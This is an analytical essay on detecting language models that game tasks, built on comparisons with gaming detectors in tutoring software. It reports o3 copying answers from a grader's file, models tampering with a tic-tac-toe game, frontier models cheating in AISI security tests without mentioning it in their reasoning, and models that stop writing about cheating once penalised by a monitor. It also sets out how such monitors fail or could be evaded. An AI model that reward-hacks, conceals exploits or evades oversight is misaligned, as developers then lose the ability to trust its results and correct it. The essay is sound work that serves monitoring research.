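Of the signals used in tutoring detectors, the pause transfers least well to models. A student can use those seconds to read or think, but a model's delay depends mostly on the hardware and how busy it is. A detector would have to count the words of reasoning before the call instead, and that is also a poor guide. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained some models to exploit a loophole and others to solve the same problems honestly, and the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way in both. Levin and colleagues used a better measure for students, comparing the time a student took with the usual time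 for that step. The equivalent for a model would compare the length of its reasoning with how much it normally writes before the same kind of call.

Repeated submissions look more promising. In the 2021 student data, the most useful feature for both the decision tree and XGBoost was how many of the last five actions were on the same step. A monitor could as easily count how often a model has resubmitted a program to the same tests. The expert rule about similar wrong answers in a row would also need little change to flag a model that changes a number in its code from 3 to 4 to 5 until a test passes.

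The rule would also flag a model that changes "<" to "<=" because an error message showed that a loop had stopped one item early. It made the same mistake with Ben, whose quick corrections in the algebra tutor looked like guesses. With a model, a monitor can also check the log to see whether each change responds to the last error message. But trying values in order is sometimes the right method. For example, a model tuning a forecasting program may test ten settings and keep the best, which is legitimate if the data used to choose the setting is separate from the data used for the final score.

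Tutoring software can identify a bottom-out hint because someone wrote that hint to give the answer. A monitor for a language model can search a tool's output for the model's final answer, but a match doesn't establish whether the model was allowed to copy it. If a user asks how high a mountain is, the search result should contain the answer and the model should copy it. When o3 copied its answers from a file meant for the grading program, the log would have contained the same kind of match. The monitor therefore needs a list of the files and websites the task allows, which developers rarely write outside of tests.

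Tutoring software has to estimate what a student knows from a few dozen answers. A developer can get a better estimate for a model by giving it the same problem repeatedly without its tools and counting the successes, as Zeng and colleagues did. But a high success rate shows only that a tool call may have been unnecessary.

### Rerunning the same moment

Once a student has read the answer in a hint, researchers can't observe how that student would have done without it. They must compare groups of students or make an estimate, as Vanacore and colleagues did when they predicted from test scores who would have gamed. A language model carries forward only the transcript and whatever it has changed in its environment during an attempt. Its developers can restore both to the moment before or after a tool or hint call, change the help, and rerun the model from there as often as they like.

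Williams and colleagues used part of this method when they replayed real conversations. To detect gaming, a developer would also alter or remove what the tool returned. Suppose a model searched for the year a bridge opened, found a page that gives 1932, and answered 1932. The developer then reruns the model twice, once with the page removed and once with the date changed to 1937.

| What the model sees | It needed the page | It knew the date but trusted the page | It answered from memory |
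|---|---|---|---|
| Original page (1932) | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 |
| No page | Wrong or no answer | 1932 | 1932 |
| Altered page (1937) | 1937 | 1937 | 1932 |

Replacing the evidence, as Ma and colleagues did, separates the last column from the other two. A second rerun with the evidence removed shows whether the model needed help. Neither rerun proves gaming. A careful model might notice that the altered page was wrong and answer 1932 in all three cases, and o3's copying from the grader's file would fall in the first column.

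Reruns also need an accurate copy of the original setting. A developer can't resend an email or repeat a payment to see what would have happened, so reruns have to simulate those tools. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT missed most calculator hacking, so a rerun could fail to reproduce the behaviour being studied.

### Finding the action that leads to cheating

Gerson and Aditya, in a short project for a research training programme, used reruns to find which of a model's actions made cheating more likely. For each action they calculated

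effect = average outcome from just after the action − average outcome from just before it.

Rerunning the model from just before the action lets it choose something else, so comparing the outcomes shows how much that choice mattered. The researchers restarted the models only between actions because people outside OpenAI and Google can't restart those companies' models partway through their reasoning.

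The models played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins, against a program that played perfectly. They gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. At any point in the official game, a model could give up a number of points set by the researchers for a hint showing the best next move. It could also cheat by tampering with the game through the computer it was running on. The researchers tracked how often models chose the hint, as a share of the attempts in which they chose either the hint or cheating.

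In one game where o3 cheated, its third action, trying to read the opposing program's code, was the most influential. In another, o3 went straight to a practice game instead, and over those few actions the share of reruns that chose the hint rose from about 50 to 80 percent. Two more games showed the same pattern. With 20 reruns at each point, a rise from 50 to 80 percent is only about twice its standard error, and choosing the largest change in a game exaggerates it. But chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern appeared in all four games.

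A detector could treat an attempt to read the opponent's code as an early warning of cheating. In o3, the attempt led to cheating even though it failed and returned only an error message, and Gerson and Aditya don't know why. GPT-5 showed no such effect, so a warning sign learned from one model may be useless for another, much as the gaming detector trained on scatterplots failed on geometry.

The same study gives some support to the old warning that blocking one trick pushes students to another. As hints took away more points, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all used fewer of them and cheated more. When a hint took away 11 points, a win with one hint left a model no better off than a loss. These three almost never asked for one at that level, but several weaker models often did. Tutors that make students wait for hints also make help harder to get, but a student who finds the wait too long can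 do the problem without help, while these models had little chance of winning honestly.

In this study, the model pressed a hint button itself. But the researchers ended each attempt at the first hint, so we can't tell whether a model would have kept asking for hints throughout the game, as a student who abuses hints would.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Shih and colleagues estimated from pauses how long students thought about a bottom-out hint. Wang and colleagues look for the point in a model's reasoning at which it could already give the rewarded answer. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a finished piece of reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately at each one, and records how often those answers earn the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A model that copies the answer can give it almost immediately, so it should score higher than one that needs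 most of its reasoning to work the answer out.

Suppose the researchers cut the reasoning at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length and sample five answers at each point. An honest solution might earn the reward 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 times, or 32 percent overall. A copied one might earn it 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5 times, or 96 percent. The method flags a response if its score is above the model's average from before training, when the researchers assume the model wasn't cheating.

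To test TRACE, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems with the correct answer placed before the question, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to use it while writing reasoning that looked normal. One, asked how many ways seven books could be arranged under certain rules, wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the correct answer and the number in the prompt. To label the cheating, the researchers changed the disguised answer to a wrong one and counted the responses that then failed.

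TRACE was tested against larger models that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. Both methods were scored by F1, which combines the share of cheating a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and runs from 0 to 1. On responses from a model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the larger models levelled off near 0.7. In programming, where the prompt contained a full solution and an instruction not to use it, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger models scored below 0.1.

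The mathematics result is strong, but the F1 score of 0.6 may not be, because F1 depends on how common cheating is in the sample. If half the responses were cheating, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67. The loopholes were also artificial, and in most of the tests cheating models met them on every problem. In a more realistic test, where only a quarter or half of the mathematics training data had loopholes, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

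TRACE can also help find a trick that nobody knew about. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the problem number as the leak, but it did not when they grouped the responses by the reader's verdicts instead. Tutor designers could use a similar method, since a detector trained on known tricks may miss the ones that students invent later.

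An honest model can look like it is gaming the system when it knows the answer to an easy question and then explains it at length. Wang and colleagues call this overthinking. They suggest measuring it on questions with no loophole and raising the detection threshold to account for it, though they have not tried this. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem because a model can guess from the options before it does any reasoning.

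The idea might extend to tool calls. If a model can already give its final answer before a search result arrives, the result probably didn't inform the answer. The study of models that zoom in on images similarly measured which answer a model favoured before each call. An early answer would be better evidence that the call was unneeded than that it was dishonest.

### Reading the reasoning

The most direct approach is to have a second model read the first one's reasoning and look for cheating. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) summarises a set of tests that Guan and colleagues proposed in December 2025 to measure how well this can work. In one type of test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer. Another type checks whether the reasoning behind a correct answer shows a valid way of reaching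 it. In the remaining tests, the monitor has to detect behaviour, such as cheating on impossible programming tasks, that researchers have labelled separately from the model's actions. Guan and colleagues also compare monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both.

They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of real cases it flags × share of other cases it leaves alone

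A monitor that flags either nothing or everything scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.64.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used this score, mostly with added hints, to follow two small models through reinforcement learning. A separate 32-billion-parameter model read their reasoning. The best average score was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Reasoning became easier to monitor in the first 300 training steps, when the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 points, depending on the training data. Later gains were smaller, and with mathematics data the score fell by 0.04.

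Training on varied data and on tasks that require following exact instructions did the most to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. Better task performance did not reliably come with more monitorable reasoning, and monitorability scores were lower on harder test problems. The lower scores are discouraging for efforts to catch models gaming difficult work, because Thaman found that exploits are more common there.

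Larger models in more realistic tasks leave even less evidence of cheating in their reasoning. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report on security tests where models had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated computer system. Some models searched the internet for the solution or attacked the testing software instead. AISI found that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the models often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write before each action, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules.

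Asking the models afterwards also worked poorly, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore used a monitor that reads the actions along with the reasoning. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. Since the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as minimums.

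A model that doesn't mention an exploit in its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding it. Wang and colleagues' largest reader did badly at catching cheating when the prompt simply gave the answer. In a follow-up experiment, they replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12. The reader then caught the cheating more easily, because the model had to write out the calculation to use it. This suggests that these monitors will do best on elaborate exploits and worst on simple copying, which is the closest parallel to using a bottom-out hint.

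### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Any of these detectors will be much less useful in ordinary conversations than in tests. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, which is better than most of the gaming detectors described earlier. The share of its flags that are right is

0.9*r* / [0.9*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)],

where *r* is how common the behaviour is. The table applies this to gaming in the 2004 classrooms and to calculator hacking by GPT-5.4. In AISI's security tests the same model cheated far more often, in 14.1 percent of runs according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

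| Behaviour | Cases per 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 cheating in security tests | 14,100 | 12,690 | 859 | 94% |
| Students gaming, 2004 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 970 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 calculator hacking | 35.2 | 32 | 1,000 | 3% |

The units differ between rows, from a 20-second observation to a chatbot reply to a long security task. But the detector is identical in every row, and its flags go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. A monitor that was right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of case would score 0.64, as Qwen3-4B did, but it would do far worse on calculator hacking, where only about one flag in 700 would be correct.

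For at least half of its calculator-hacking flags to be correct, the illustrative detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 3,200 honest replies. Measuring an error rate that low would take a lot of checking, because a sample of 1,000 honest replies would usually contain no false alarms.

The low share of correct flags matters most if a flag has consequences, such as blocking a reply, and less if it only prompts a review. The detector reduces 100,000 replies to about 1,030, which a second, more expensive check can then examine. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 29 correct flags and 10 false alarms, so 74 percent of the remaining flags would again be correct. Two models reading the same reasoning would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a better second check would use different evidence, such as a rerun with the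 tool's output altered. Running it on 1,030 replies would cost about a hundredth as much as running it on all 100,000.

A rough detector is less suitable for estimating how often something happens. The example detector would flag about 29 times as many replies as there are real cases. A developer could subtract the expected false alarms, but if the true false-alarm rate were 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected count would be too high by about 100 cases, three times the number of real ones.

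People also have to review some of the flags, which is easier when they can see why the detector raised them. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) reviews several gaming detectors built for the same algebra tutor and reports that an expert's simple patterns were easier for people to use than a machine-learned model. A reviewer can check "three similar wrong answers in a row" against the log in seconds, which is harder with a score computed from 153 features.

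### Training a model against its detector

If developers penalise whatever a detector flags, a model may learn to avoid the flag and keep the behaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker of OpenAI (not the Baker of the classroom studies) and colleagues reported that models under strong pressure from a monitor that read their reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Wang and colleagues expect the same problem with TRACE, where a model could score well by producing the copied answer only after completing its reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

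The usual reply is to keep the detector out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. This helps, but if developers discard every version of a model that the detector flags and release the first one that passes, there is still some pressure toward models that evade it. Developers can reduce that pressure by using the flags to find loopholes and close them, as Thaman did, because hiding an exploit from the detector brings no benefit once the exploit stops working.

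Training against a detector can sometimes help. Ma and colleagues rewarded a search agent for passing their evidence-replacement test, and the agent became harder to distract with a useless tool. A test that changes the evidence is harder to pass through wording alone, but a developer would still want to check the result with a different test that was kept out of training.

### New models and old detectors

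Levin and colleagues found that several detectors no longer worked after tutoring software had changed over 16 years. AI companies release new models every few months, and the contrast between o3 and GPT-5 in the tic-tac-toe games suggests that a detector that works on one model could fail on the next.

Developers can produce new labels whenever they need them, which gives them an advantage over schools. They can plant a known loophole in a few hundred tasks, run the new model, and use wrong hints to find out when it cheats. To get labels, Levin and colleagues needed a person to read about 600 excerpts. TRACE also sets its threshold from the model under study, so part of the recalibration is automatic.

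A model that recognises a planted loophole as a test may leave it alone, a problem that classroom data don't have. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all standard tests as tests when asked. If a model does avoid the planted loopholes, the detector would look accurate on the few cases it was given and miss the ones in real use. Someone would still need to check a sample of real transcripts by hand, but at the rate of calculator hacking, a random sample of 600 replies would most likely contain no cases.

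### Reasoning that reveals less

Monitors have relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

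OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to some likely causes. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

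This would weaken TRACE as well as the monitors that read for signs of cheating. If a model can solve a hard problem in its first few words, its honest answers will also come early, and TRACE will wrongly flag them as copied. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but more real copying would go undetected.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. The reward uses no monitor or labels, so the model has no particular detector to fool. They tested the training on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However, reasoning that predicts an answer could still leave out where the answer came from. For example, a model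 that copied 48 from a problem number could write reasoning that leads to 48 without mentioning the copying.

Tutoring detectors never had access to students' thoughts, so those that work from actions should work just as well when a model's reasoning reveals nothing. A simple rule could detect calculator hacking by flagging any reply that includes a claim to have looked something up when the log contains a calculation and no search. Because the rule compares a claim with a record, it might achieve the very low false-alarm rate needed for rare behaviour, although nobody seems to have published a test of one. It would miss a model that runs a real search and ignores the results. A developer could catch that only by rerunning the model with different search results.
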